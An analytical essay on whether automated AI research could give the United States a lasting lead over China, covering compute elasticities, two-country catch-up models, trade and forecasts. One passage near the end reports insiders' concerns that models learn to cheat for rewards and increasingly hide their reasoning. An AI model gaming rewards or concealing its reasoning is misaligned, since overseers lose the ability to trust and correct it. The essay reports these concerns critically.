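Their second model gave the opposite result. It assumes that progress depends on the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its best AI models. As AI models grow, each experiment needs more compute, so experiments have become more expensive relative to researchers even though compute has become cheaper. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. A negative value is impossible in theory, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

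Neither number is reliable, partly because there were only 27 observations, one per company per year. The researchers had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption especially weakens the second model, because it makes the number of large experiments a company could run the same every year. Some of the wage data came from job advertisements.

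The two models differ because they make different assumptions about how much a small experiment reveals about a large AI model. AI researchers could get around the limit if they became steadily better at predicting large-scale results from small tests. More efficient algorithms alone wouldn't be enough in this model, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and final training runs by the same proportion and leave the number of possible experiments unchanged.

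People at AI companies and their critics have the same disagreement, but they express it as the productivity gain needed to double overall progress. In an argument about its Mythos model, Anthropic estimated that this would take a gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what it had observed. Redwood Research guesses in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that a fivefold gain would be enough. In the equal-weights example, Anthropic's figure corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.5 and Redwood's to about 0.75. Both are below 1, so even Redwood's more optimistic guess implies that compute would eventually become a bottleneck if it stopped growing.

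In August 2026 OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and the compute used for Astra-class training and experiments fell by 59% in a week. Researchers moved about 85% of the freed capacity to other models within the same week, according to OpenAI. They evidently had more experiments waiting than chips to run them on, as one would expect if compute already limits research. This evidence doesn't show how useful the extra experiments were.

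### The case for an explosion and the objections to it

In a September 2026 paper, Chan and colleagues say they think AI could automate most AI research within a few years and that an explosion in AI progress could follow. They judge that productivity gains are not yet large enough to sustain acceleration without more people or chips, but that newer systems are probably getting close. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, and employees of OpenAI and Anthropic.

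They argue that because progress would slow dramatically with a tenth as many researchers, ten times more might speed it up a lot. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5, cutting labour to a tenth reduces output by 82%, while raising it tenfold adds only 82%. With an elasticity of 2, the same cut reduces output by just 57%. So we would expect losing researchers to cause a severe slowdown if compute were the bottleneck.

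Another objection is that some discoveries, such as the transformer, give large gains when developers train with a lot of compute and small ones when they train with little. If many past advances were like this, even a much larger number of researchers couldn't make similar advances at the same rate with a fixed supply of chips.

Some steps also take a fixed amount of time, such as frontier training runs, which can last three months or more. A laboratory that made a year's progress every five weeks couldn't wait that long, so it would have to keep improving a model it had already trained or train new ones much faster. Both are possible, since post-training can improve a model a lot and training efficiency is rising, but nobody knows how far either can go.

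Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University doubt that more research output means more progress. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they point out that the number of AI papers had been doubling in less than two years while researchers kept concentrating on the same popular ideas. An automated laboratory could have the same problem on a larger scale if all its researchers were copies of one model. The objection is weaker if the copies can easily test unpopular ideas, which human researchers often avoid to protect their careers.

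A lack of data is less of a problem for AI research than for many other fields. Internet text is running short, but an AI system that changes a training program can run it and see whether the result improved. Tasks without quick feedback, such as choosing a research direction, may be the last that people have to do themselves. Davidson and three economists have shown that fast enough automation could produce explosive growth despite these tasks. Their result covers hardware as well as software and shows only what is possible in principle.

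### A single speed-up or a self-sustaining one

The argument that it will be too late to catch up depends on four claims, and the evidence at least partly supports the first. AI does most of the coding and a growing share of the other research work, while people still choose the direction and often step in when harder tasks go wrong. For the second claim, that automation accelerates progress, there is good evidence from one company, Anthropic. Its pace has very probably risen, and AI is probably the main reason, though the true speedup could be well below twofold.

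That doubling doesn't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself, because a measurement of roughly two is consistent with either a high or a low elasticity. In the worked example with an elasticity of 2, a 3.3-fold rise in labour doubles output, and more labour would raise it much further. With an elasticity of 0.5, no amount of AI labour could more than double output.

A repeat of METR's assessment in 2027 could distinguish a feedback loop from a bottleneck. The result would favour a feedback loop if the pace kept rising while compute grew at its usual rate, and a bottleneck if the pace settled near twice the old rate. METR saw no sign of a limit in algorithms, compute or data that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it has little confidence in that finding, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the study. Some further acceleration therefore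 seems more likely than not. A software intelligence explosion is a serious possibility, but the case for one still depends on two numbers, r and σ, whose estimates fall on both sides of 1.

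## What two-country models predict

The estimates of r and σ describe a developer or a country working alone. A latecomer also learns from the leader, and its chips and income limit what it can do with that knowledge. Several researchers have therefore modeled two countries, or two developers with unequal budgets, together. Nobody has measured the most important inputs to these models, so they can't forecast when China will catch up, but they can show which assumptions make a lead last or fade.

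### How long a halted leader stays ahead

In the simplest version of Gan's model, the follower's own research adds a fixed amount, a, each month, and diffusion closes a share δ of the remaining gap. If the leader halts when the gap is G₀, the gap G shrinks at the rate a + δG, so after t months it is

G = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ.

Setting G to zero gives the catch-up formula introduced earlier:

T* = ln(1 + u) / δ, where u = δG₀ / a.

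Before the halt, a follower that was keeping pace advanced by a + δG₀ a month, so its lag was G₀ / (a + δG₀) months. Dividing T* by that lag gives (1 + u) ln(1 + u) / u, which depends only on u, the ratio of diffusion to the follower's own research. If the follower learns nothing from the leader, the result is 1, and a six-month lag takes six months to close. If u is 3.9, meaning that about 80% of the follower's progress comes from the leader, the result is 2, and the same lag takes twelve months to close.

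The follower spends most of its catch-up time closing the last part of the gap. In the earlier example of a six-point gap, it closes the first three points in less than four months and the last three in more than eight.

The twelve-month catch-up time is an input to the model, not a finding. Gan took it and the six-month lag from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and calculated how much of the follower's progress would have to come from diffusion. With the same catch-up time, diffusion would supply 94% of that progress if the lag were four months, but 58% if it were eight.

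In the full model, compute doubles every six months and research speeds up as AI improves. Fitting it to the same two targets gives a δ of 0.106 a month and puts the follower's own research at 0.131 times the leader's pace. Gan then held the lag at six months and varied how much of the follower's progress comes from diffusion. As that share fell from 81% to 41%, the catch-up time fell from 12 months to 7.6 months.

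Even with no diffusion, a follower with as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4 months to reach the leader's current level. That is less than its lag, because it would have more chips than the leader had when making the same progress. A state programme that replaced copying with domestic research could therefore leave China's visible lag unchanged while greatly reducing how long American companies could stop before China caught up.

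The leader can lengthen the catch-up time by making its models harder to copy or by restricting the follower's chips. In Gan's simulations, halving diffusion adds 2.9 months, cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter adds 1.5, and halving the growth of its research capacity adds 1.3. These cuts differ in size, so the results don't show that copying matters more than chips. In the simple version of the model, a 10% cut in either diffusion or the follower's own research adds about 0.6 months.

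### When the leader keeps going

Now suppose the leader advances at a steady pace ν. The gap changes at the rate ν − a − δG, and it moves toward the level at which this is zero:

G* = (ν − a) / δ.

Measuring capability in months of the leader's progress sets ν to 1 and turns this resting gap into a lag. With a at 0.131 and δ at 0.106, the lag is (1 − 0.131) / 0.106, or 8.2 months. A follower that started six months behind would advance at 0.77 times the leader's pace (0.131 + 0.106 × 6). It would fall further behind until the lag reached about eight months, when it would have enough to copy to match the leader's pace.

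| Case | Resting gap, in months of progress at the leader's original pace | Resting lag |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 8.2 | 8.2 months |
| Follower's own research doubled | 7.0 | 7.0 months |
| Diffusion halved | 16.4 | 16.4 months |
| Both countries' research ten times as fast | 82 | 8.2 months |
| Only the leader's research ten times as fast | 93 | 9.3 months |

These figures use assumed inputs to illustrate the formula and are not estimates for China. They also combine constant speeds with values that Gan fitted to an accelerating model.

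If both countries speed up tenfold, the follower stays about eight months behind, but those eight months contain almost seven years of progress at the old pace. If only the leader speeds up, as in the last row, the lag grows by just a month. In this model the lag can never settle above 1/δ, or 9.4 months, however fast the leader goes, because a wider gap gives the follower more to copy.

Whether automated AI research would end the chance to catch up depends heavily on that assumption, which is hard to believe at extreme speeds. The follower would have to absorb about ten times as much new knowledge each month, possibly with no more chips. The leader might also stop selling its best models. If δ fell to 0.02, the resting lag would be 43 months.

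A leader can also slow down a great deal before the follower overtakes it. In Gan's accelerating model, the leader normally devotes half its compute to making models more capable. It could cut that share to about 0.9% and stay ahead, though its lead would eventually become very small.

### When a lead feeds on itself

Unlike Gan's model, Sytsma's allows a gap between two countries to make itself wider. He calls the result a decisive economic advantage. The name echoes "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* for a lead large enough to allow "complete world domination".

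Bostrom's term describes a position of overwhelming strength, however an actor reached it, while Sytsma's describes an economic process that can start from a modest lead. That process gives the leader the means to dominate but doesn't determine whether the leader would use them.

The model tracks the gaps between two blocs in technology (x), adoption (z), hardware (h) and income (y), each measured as the logarithm of the ratio between them. Leaving out the leader's temporary head start, the yearly changes are:

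- technology gap: λₓx + βz
- adoption gap: ρx + λ_z z
- hardware gap: λ_h h + μy

The three λ values give each gap's effect on itself. A negative value means the follower closes the gap through imitation and investment. A positive λₓ means better AI helps the leader build even better AI faster than the follower can copy it, which is how Sytsma represents an intelligence explosion. The other three parameters link the gaps. β is how much a country improves its AI by using it widely, ρ is how strongly better AI encourages wider use, and μ is how strongly extra income increases hardware.

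When hardware is plentiful, a lead fades only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. An intelligence explosion always violates the second condition, because λ_z is negative throughout the model. The second condition can also fail without an intelligence explosion. Suppose the technology and adoption gaps would each fade at 20% a year on their own, so that λₓλ_z is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, βρ is 0.01 and the lead fades. If both are 0.3, βρ is 0.09 and the lead grows, because wider use improves the AI, and better AI widens its use, faster than the follower can imitate either.

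Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, since a country can't run more AI than its data centres can handle. The scarcity can also protect the lead, because a lower-income follower can't match the leader's investment in data centres. How quickly other kinds of capital adjust mainly affects the timing and size of the income gap.

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each, drawing the inputs at random and giving the leader a head start of between three months and two years. The two blocs converged in about 20% of the runs. In about half, the leader's income reached a hundred times the follower's, which requires it to grow roughly 26 percentage points a year faster. An intelligence explosion occurred in 96% of these runs, which took about ten years on average to reach the hundredfold gap. Among the hundredfold runs without an intelligence explosion, reinvestment in hardware drove 80 and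 learning through wider use drove two.

A longer head start hardly changed how often the blocs converged, but it made the gaps larger. When capital adjusted quickly, a hundredfold gap opened in 46% of runs with a three-month head start and in 62% with a two-year head start.

Sytsma also tested two policies that a follower could adopt late, once the leader's income was already five times its own. Full-stack denial restricts the leader's access to chips and slows both its research and its building of data centres. Ecosystem containment limits the use of the leader's AI in other countries. The table gives the share of hundredfold gaps that each policy averted within the 20 years.

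| Late policy | With an intelligence explosion | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Acting earlier helped. Strong denial averted about a quarter of the explosion cases when the follower began well before the fivefold gap. The 92.8% figure comes from only about 80 runs, because few hundredfold gaps arose without an explosion.

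Denial is also an odd policy for China, since the United States and its allies control most of the advanced chip supply. China is more likely to build up its own hardware. Only the gap between the two blocs matters in the equations, so this build-up could have much the same effect as slowing the leader's construction. However, Sytsma didn't simulate such a state programme.

### How far the inputs decide the result

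Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about 62% of the runs had a positive λₓ, which builds in an intelligence explosion from the start. No run with a positive λₓ can converge within the ranges he used for the other parameters. The 20% of runs that converged therefore all came from the other 38%, so slightly more than half of the runs without an explosion converged.

The hundredfold gaps depend even more on this choice. Of roughly 2,500 runs with an explosion, 1,942 (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of roughly 1,500 runs without one, only 82 (about 5%) did. Someone who thinks an explosion is 20% likely should therefore put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 20%, even if they accept everything else in the model. The simulations are little guide to how probable economic dominance is, but they show how strongly it depends on AI improving itself.

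The top of the range comes from a rough calculation. Sytsma began with the current pace of software progress, in which effective compute doubles about every six months, or grows by about 1.4 a year in logarithms. He assumed that automated research would make this four times as fast, adding three times the current pace. He also assumed that half of software progress matters for the overall quality of a country's technology, and that a quarter of the leader's extra speed stays out of the follower's reach. Multiplying 1.4 × 3 × 0.5 × 0.25 gives 0.53, which he rounded down to 0.50. If only a tenth of the extra speed stayed with the leader, the top of the range would be 0.21, and drawing evenly from the range would produce an explosion in about 41% of runs.

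The other inputs also favour divergence. β and ρ each range from 0 to 1, so their product averages 0.25, while the strongest convergence that the ranges allow gives a λₓλ_z of only 0.108. Even at that value, with plentiful hardware, a lead would grow in about 65% of random draws of β and ρ. Sytsma acknowledges that there is no historical evidence for either parameter.

The most important disagreement between the two models is probably the speed of diffusion. Diffusion alone would close half the gap in six and a half months at Gan's rate, but would take 2.3 years at the fastest rate Sytsma allows. Sytsma based that rate on how quickly companies' research loses its value, while Gan's follows from the AI Futures Project's judgement about catch-up time. China's lag since 2023 fits Gan's rate better, at least for AI models themselves. But in that period the leading companies usually sold access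 to their best models within weeks or months of building them. Factories, skills and hardware may also spread much more slowly than the methods for training a model.

Some simplifications make Sytsma's gaps too extreme. His parameters stay constant, so a gap that starts to grow keeps growing. If imitation became stronger as the gap widened, the gap would level off at a very large but finite size. He also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely, although relaxing this assumption mostly changes the timing. Models of this kind have had little outside checking. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, recommends that independent institutions challenge the assumptions of influential models of AI and publish how sensitive the results are to them.

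### Could one country outgrow all the others?

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson uses economic growth theory to raise a similar worry. If two economies both grow at 3% a year, the ratio of their sizes stays the same. But if AI can do all work, including physical work, an economy can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Growth then speeds up as the economy gets bigger.

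Davidson illustrates this with the equation Y = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), in which each economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If one economy starts at 2 and another at 1, with k at 0.01, they initially grow at 2% and 1% a year. They reach 10 and 1.7 after 40 years, and 100 and just under 2 after 49 years. The larger economy becomes infinite in year 50, so the equation can only describe a period before growth runs into physical limits.

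Trade weakens the argument. Countries that trade freely grow somewhat like one large economy, so if the rest of the world traded with one another, a country would need more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has a quarter. Davidson thinks AI could raise its share above half, since a rise like Britain's during the industrial revolution would bring it to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

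No country makes everything it needs, especially advanced chips, so cutting off trade might temporarily reduce everyone's output to a third of its previous level. Davidson isn't convinced by this objection, because a country whose economy doubled every year would soon recover, and it could instead reduce trade gradually. Allies might also fear that once their bloc had left everyone else behind, it would split and the larger part would leave the smaller part behind. He thinks a shared ideology or credible promises could prevent that.

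Davidson takes diffusion much more seriously. American AI companies would have abundant machine labour to sell, while most of the world's factories, workers and raw materials are outside the United States. The companies would earn the most by letting their systems direct, for example, German workers in German factories, and the new robots would then be built and owned largely abroad. To stop this, Washington would have to block profitable sales by competing American firms. Davidson tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the rest, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He thinks this would most likely happen through an American-led bloc that extends today's chip controls.

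A reader commenting on the essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* on the forum LessWrong argues that diffusion would fall sharply once AI does the research, because no human employees would know the secrets and so none could leak them or spy for a rival. The reader adds that a head start of years, or perhaps months, could be enough. This argument is plausible for theft and leaks, but it doesn't address companies that sell their products abroad, which is the route Davidson worries about most.

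A temporary lead could also become permanent if the leader used it to claim resources that nobody owns yet. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. A country with 90% of world output might take 90% of the energy available in space, and keep that share after others had copied its technology. This argument depends on capabilities far beyond today's, and it is more about how a country would keep its dominance than how it would gain it.

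### Gaps that shrink on one scale and grow on another

A different group of models implies that followers will catch up simply because extra compute brings diminishing gains. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) compared a leading developer whose training spending grows 3.57-fold a year with a "meek" developer that always spends $1,000. Each year, both get 1.4 times as much computing per dollar, and better algorithms make that computing 2.8 times as effective. The small developer's effective compute therefore grows about fourfold a year, and the large one's about fourteenfold.

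Capability is measured by loss, which is how badly a model predicts text. The excess of loss over its minimum possible value is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.155, so doubling compute removes only about a tenth of the excess. If the two developers start level, the gap in loss between them widens for about 3.3 years, until it is 24% of the excess they started with. It then shrinks to about 10% of that starting excess after ten years, although the large developer is by then spending over 300,000 times as much as the small one.

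China is in a much better position than the small developer, because its spending is growing too. But the calculation assumes that every algorithmic improvement reaches everyone. Gundlach and colleagues also doubt that their result holds for newer methods. A model that learns to predict a fixed body of human text has less and less left to learn, but one that practises tasks or trains on AI-generated data can acquire skills that aren't in the text. Their evidence from real models is mixed. Models that were cheap to run were quickly catching up with the best, but in a comparison by model size, the gap seemed to stay constant or grow.

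*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), a July 2026 follow-up by some of the same researchers, narrows the original claim. It proves that a gap like this always closes eventually on a measure with an upper limit, such as a test scored out of 100. On a measure with no limit, the gap generally closes only if scores rise extremely slowly with compute, more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. Otherwise the leader keeps or extends its advantage.

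The gap between the same two models can therefore shrink on one measure while it grows on another. Suppose a task consists of many steps, each with a small chance of a fatal mistake. The table compares each model's success rate on a 100-step task with the longest task it completes half the time.

| | Leader | Follower | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early error rate per step | 0.1% | 0.2% | |
| Success on 100 steps | 90% | 82% | 9 points |
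| Longest task at 50% success | 693 steps | 346 steps | 347 steps |
| Later error rate per step | 0.01% | 0.04% | |
| Success on 100 steps | 99% | 96% | 3 points |
| Longest task at 50% success | 6,931 steps | 1,733 steps | 5,198 steps |

Either of the later models can do the short task, but someone who wants to leave an AI system working on a research project for weeks has much more reason to pay for the leader's. Fogelson and colleagues warn that the gap between the United States and China could likewise shrink on one measure while growing on a similar one.

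Chip controls will therefore work differently for different capabilities. When a follower only needs to pass a threshold, such as reliably finding a known kind of software flaw, controls delay it but don't stop it. When more capability keeps adding value, controls can maintain a lasting gap. In a contest where the better system wins, even a tiny lead may be decisive. Catching up could also take so long that the leader gains a great deal first, since these gaps usually widen before they close. For automated AI research, measures with no upper limit seem the better guide, because a laboratory can always use more ability to make discoveries.

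### What a compute bottleneck would mean for unequal countries

Automated research would make a shortage of chips worse for the follower, whether or not compute is a bottleneck. Suppose the follower has as many human researchers as the leader but a tenth of its chips. Whitfill and Wu's formula, with equal weights on researchers and compute, gives the follower's research output as a share of the leader's:

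| Elasticity of substitution | People do the research | AI does the research |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18% | 10% |
| 1 | 32% | 10% |
| 2 | 43% | 10% |

While people do the research, the follower's staff partly make up for its lack of chips, especially when the elasticity is high. Once AI does the research, the researchers also run on chips, so the follower has a tenth as much of both inputs as the leader and produces a tenth as much output, whatever the elasticity. This assumes that both countries' AI researchers are equally good and need the same computing power to run. If the follower's were a generation older, its share would be lower.

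If research output sets the pace of progress, these shares can be used in Gan's formula for the resting gap. With diffusion at 0.106 a month, the follower's lag would settle at five to eight months before automation and about eight and a half months after it. If diffusion were only a quarter as strong, the lag after automation would settle at 34 months. Losing research capacity therefore matters most when the follower can no longer learn much from the leader.

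A bottleneck (an elasticity below 1) would still help the follower in one respect, because it would limit how much progress the leader could make by adding AI researchers to a fixed stock of chips. The leader would then be much less likely to achieve the self-sustaining explosion that produces nearly all of Sytsma's hundredfold gaps.

The follower would face the same limit at a tenth of the leader's level, and neither country could raise it much without more chips. Progress would depend on who could build data centres and fill them with chips fastest, and the leader in Sytsma's model can turn its higher income into a lasting advantage in that race. The race would be slower than a software explosion, so a state programme that takes ten years to develop chipmaking machines would have more time to affect the outcome.

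The follower's starting point would also matter more. In Gan's full model, quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of progress. On that assumption, a follower six months behind, with a tenth of the leader's compute and no diffusion, would need about 11 months to catch a leader that had halted. If progress rose in direct proportion to compute, it would need about 15 months.

More chips would also help the follower against a leader that keeps advancing. Suppose AI does the research and the follower raises its compute from a tenth of the leader's to half. The follower's lag then settles at 4.7 months instead of 8.5 if diffusion happens at Gan's rate, and at 19 months instead of 34 if it happens at a quarter of that rate.

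## What forecasters, companies and officials expect

The two-country models depend on numbers that nobody has measured, so people who have to act now rely on judgement. Forecasts are weaker evidence than test results or shipment records, but they can still be useful if the people making them give reasons, have predicted well before, or know something outsiders don't, such as how good a laboratory's unreleased AI models are. However, many people with inside knowledge also stand to gain from being believed.

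### Anthropic's two versions of 2028

In a May 2026 paper, Anthropic described two scenarios for the competition in 2028. In the one it hopes for, Washington has tightened its chip controls and curbed distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. When an American laboratory makes an advance as large as Mythos Preview, China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. Chinese developers find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

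In the other version, Washington has taken no further action and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China compensates by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, while Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap computing to poorer countries. The post introducing the paper describes China as "even overtaking America", but the detailed scenario never explains how that would happen.

The two-country arithmetic partly supports Anthropic's claim that a lead in compute compounds. Automation makes a chip shortage more damaging to the follower, but the lag grows only slightly unless copying also becomes harder.

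The paper gives no calculation for its figure of 12 to 24 months, but a rough one is possible using Gan's illustrative inputs and a six-month lag in mid-2026. Diffusion would have to fall immediately by about 40% for the lag to reach 12 months by mid-2028, and by more than 90% for it to reach 24 months. A 12-month lag seems possible if the controls work well, but a 24-month lag would require cutting off nearly everything China learns from the United States, including from published research.

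Anthropic asks Washington to do three things:

- stop chip smuggling and the renting of restricted chips abroad, and tighten controls on chipmaking equipment;
- deter distillation, for example by making it clearly illegal and helping companies share intelligence about it;
- promote exports of American AI.

According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, the November rule on overseas data centres grants part of the first request but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. Head Topics also reports that President Trump has suggested Nvidia could sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese buyers in a few years, after newer chips have overtaken them.

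Anthropic would benefit commercially from all three policies, and The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks* reports that the company has filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Its forecasting record is mixed. In March 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. More than a year later, the share at Anthropic itself had risen, but only to a little over 80%.

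Trump's estimate of the current US lead is higher than any public test from 2026 supports. In September he said the United States was ahead by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He may know about unreleased models, but he was also explaining why he wouldn't slow American companies down.

### What a lead would be good for

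Some critics doubt that a lead in models would bring what Anthropic expects. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) responds to a September essay in which Amodei made a similar case. Bauschard accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country must lead in, by how much and for how long, and why models should matter more than factories, energy, minerals and alliances. He adds that if AI becomes powerful enough to outweigh these, it isn't obvious that the American government would still control it.

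That objection shows that Anthropic's argument is missing a step, but a modest lead can still have some immediate value. With access to Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker with the same model could have looked for the same bugs. A lead of a few months could therefore matter a lot in hacking, even if it made little difference to steel production.

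The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* focuses less on who is winning the AI race than on the danger of seeing it as winner-takes-all. It argues that this view makes conflict more likely, possibly over Taiwan, where Nvidia's best chips are made. If the Chinese government believed the United States was close to a permanent lead, it would have more reason to take risks to prevent it.

### The state merger in AI 2027

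*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed public forecast of a Chinese state AI effort. It is a story about two invented companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China. In the story, China's leader, who had distrusted software companies, begins to nationalise AI research in mid-2026. Chinese companies have to share what they learn, and over the next year their best researchers join one group led by DeepCent at a new data centre beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant.

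| | *AI 2027*'s picture of 2026 | By December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's lag | About six months | About half a year |
| Chinese developers | Merging into one group | Separate and competing |
| China's chips | Almost half work for the group, which also gets over 80% of new ones | Spread among companies, cities and telecom operators |
| Research speed at the leading company | AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress by about the end of the year | Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
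| Copying | Spies plan to steal model weights | American companies allege large-scale distillation |

The forecast predicted the technical trends well, though METR's figure for Anthropic measures something slightly different from the figure in the story. Its predictions about Chinese politics were poor. Beijing has founded a national data company, and state-owned telecom companies have bought stakes in DeepSeek, but these steps tie developers to the state without merging the developers with each other.

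There was some reason to take the group seriously, because in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, Daniel Kokotajlo had predicted chip export controls and $100 million training runs, although he also got many things wrong. The group called 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, but its members' median estimates were somewhat later. They also warned that their forecast was much less reliable after 2026.

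In the story, Beijing merges its companies because it sees that it is falling behind. If the gap keeps widening as it did in late 2026, Chinese leaders might have the same motive. A merger would reduce duplicated work and allow more chips to be used for each training run. It would also end the competition that produced DeepSeek and Moonshot, and leave China with fewer groups independently deciding which research to pursue.

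RAND made a less dramatic forecast in June 2025, before AI had visibly sped up American research. It judged that China would probably remain "at least a close second" because its developers benefit from both private competition and state investment. This forecast has held so far, but it is easy to get right because it gives no number for "close" and allows for China coming first.

### Whether Beijing is racing for AGI

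A state merger of the kind in *AI 2027* would make most sense if Beijing's top priority were artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly any intellectual task as well as a person. American analysts disagree about whether it is, and Chinese public sources are imperfect evidence. *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* found that many Chinese reports left out the race with the United States. Personal blogs, which the state regulates less, covered it more openly.

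*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes officials who want AI throughout the economy in forms they can monitor and steer. They most fear that it could be used against the government. In September China's spy chief, Chen Yixin, warned publicly about AI's use in "cognitive warfare against China".

Johnson (2025), in *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, disputes the view that China cares only about applications. He points out that the 2017 plan already mentioned theories of general AI. In 2018 Xi Jinping told the Politburo that scientists should venture into AI's uncharted territory, and in April 2025 he told it to seize the initiative and win the advantage. Johnson concludes that Beijing sees frontier research and wide adoption as supporting each other.

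His evidence is stronger for local governments than for the national government. The city of Beijing has backed an institute for general AI since 2020, and its 2023 policy included the phrase "exploring new paths toward AGI". At the national level, the passages he quotes from AI Plus concern agents, scientific models and "AI-native enterprises", and none mentions AGI. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less ambitious goal.

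Much of the state-backed AGI work also differs from what American companies are doing. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a project by Huawei, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and a local development zone to pursue general intelligence through AI that interacts with the physical world. Such projects do little for now to help China match American models, but they could give it an advantage if large language models aren't enough to reach general intelligence.

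Company leaders are more direct. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that AGI was his company's goal. Such statements help attract investors and researchers, but DeepSeek had no outside investors when Liang said this.

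State support for these companies may also vary. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, find that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between control and growth since 2017, depending on how strong Beijing thinks its technology and economy are. If Beijing thought China was falling behind, it would therefore probably loosen its rules and spend more. The evidence as a whole suggests that Beijing sees AGI as one of several goals and has not yet reorganised the economy to get there first.

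### Whether adoption matters more than being first

If Jeff Ding is right, Beijing's emphasis on adoption is sensible. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that nations have gained power far more by using new general-purpose technologies widely than by inventing them or dominating the newest industry. Germany led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the leading economic power because it used machine tools across many industries and trained large numbers of ordinary engineers to work with them. In the 1980s, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, but American businesses used computers more widely.

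On this view, a latecomer whose models are half a year behind has lost very little, since companies take far longer than that to reorganise around a new tool. The number of people who know how to use it matters more. Ding thinks China is weak in this respect, although some evidence suggests otherwise. According to VandeHei, more than half of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 went to China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) cites data suggesting that Chinese models can do about 75% of the engineering tasks one company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. Robots and cheap models make adoption easier, but they don't show that Chinese firms are becoming more productive.

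Automated research is the main challenge to Ding's argument. A factory owner may need years to change how people work, but an AI laboratory can give its newest model to its researchers the day it is ready. If that model speeds up development of the next one, the benefit of being first grows before most of the economy has adopted the technology. Anthropic similarly expects armies to take only weeks to field some new weapons capabilities.

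Both arguments could be right about different things. A lead could grow quickly in laboratories and in hacking, which depend mostly on software, while factories and hospitals changed slowly in both countries. In that case, China's adoption policy would protect the country from a lag of a few months in ordinary economic competition. The policy would protect China much less if automated research turned those months into a capability gap as large as the one between GPT-4 and today's models.

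### If American companies slow down

The leader might also slow itself down. In August 2026 OpenAI delayed its Astra model because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached the "critical" risk level in its own safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). It released Astra only weeks later, on 3 September. In late November, Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic thought their unreleased models might be too dangerous to release. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises the concerns: training can teach models to cheat for rewards, and the strongest models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some insiders want to stop training new models.

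A US company's decision to withhold a model doesn't help China if the company continues its research. In August Anthropic had no plans to release a system it called Model 2, but its staff used it heavily for coding and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Chinese developers can't distil a model without access to it, so public tests of released models might show China catching up while the true gap was growing.

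A pause in training would help China much more if all the leading American developers took part. If only Anthropic stopped, OpenAI would still advance the American frontier. Partial delays are already happening. Business Today's *'Stop training new models'* reports that Anthropic postponed the pre-training of a recent model to strengthen its security.

In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposes that developers slow down enough for safety work to keep up, rather than pause, and that outside evaluators work inside each company. He thinks American companies can slow down only as far as their lead over China allows, and he wants tighter controls to widen that lead over the next three to five years. But the relevant limit is the catch-up time, which on Gan's assumptions is about twice the visible lag, so American companies may have more room to slow down than Amodei's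 argument implies.

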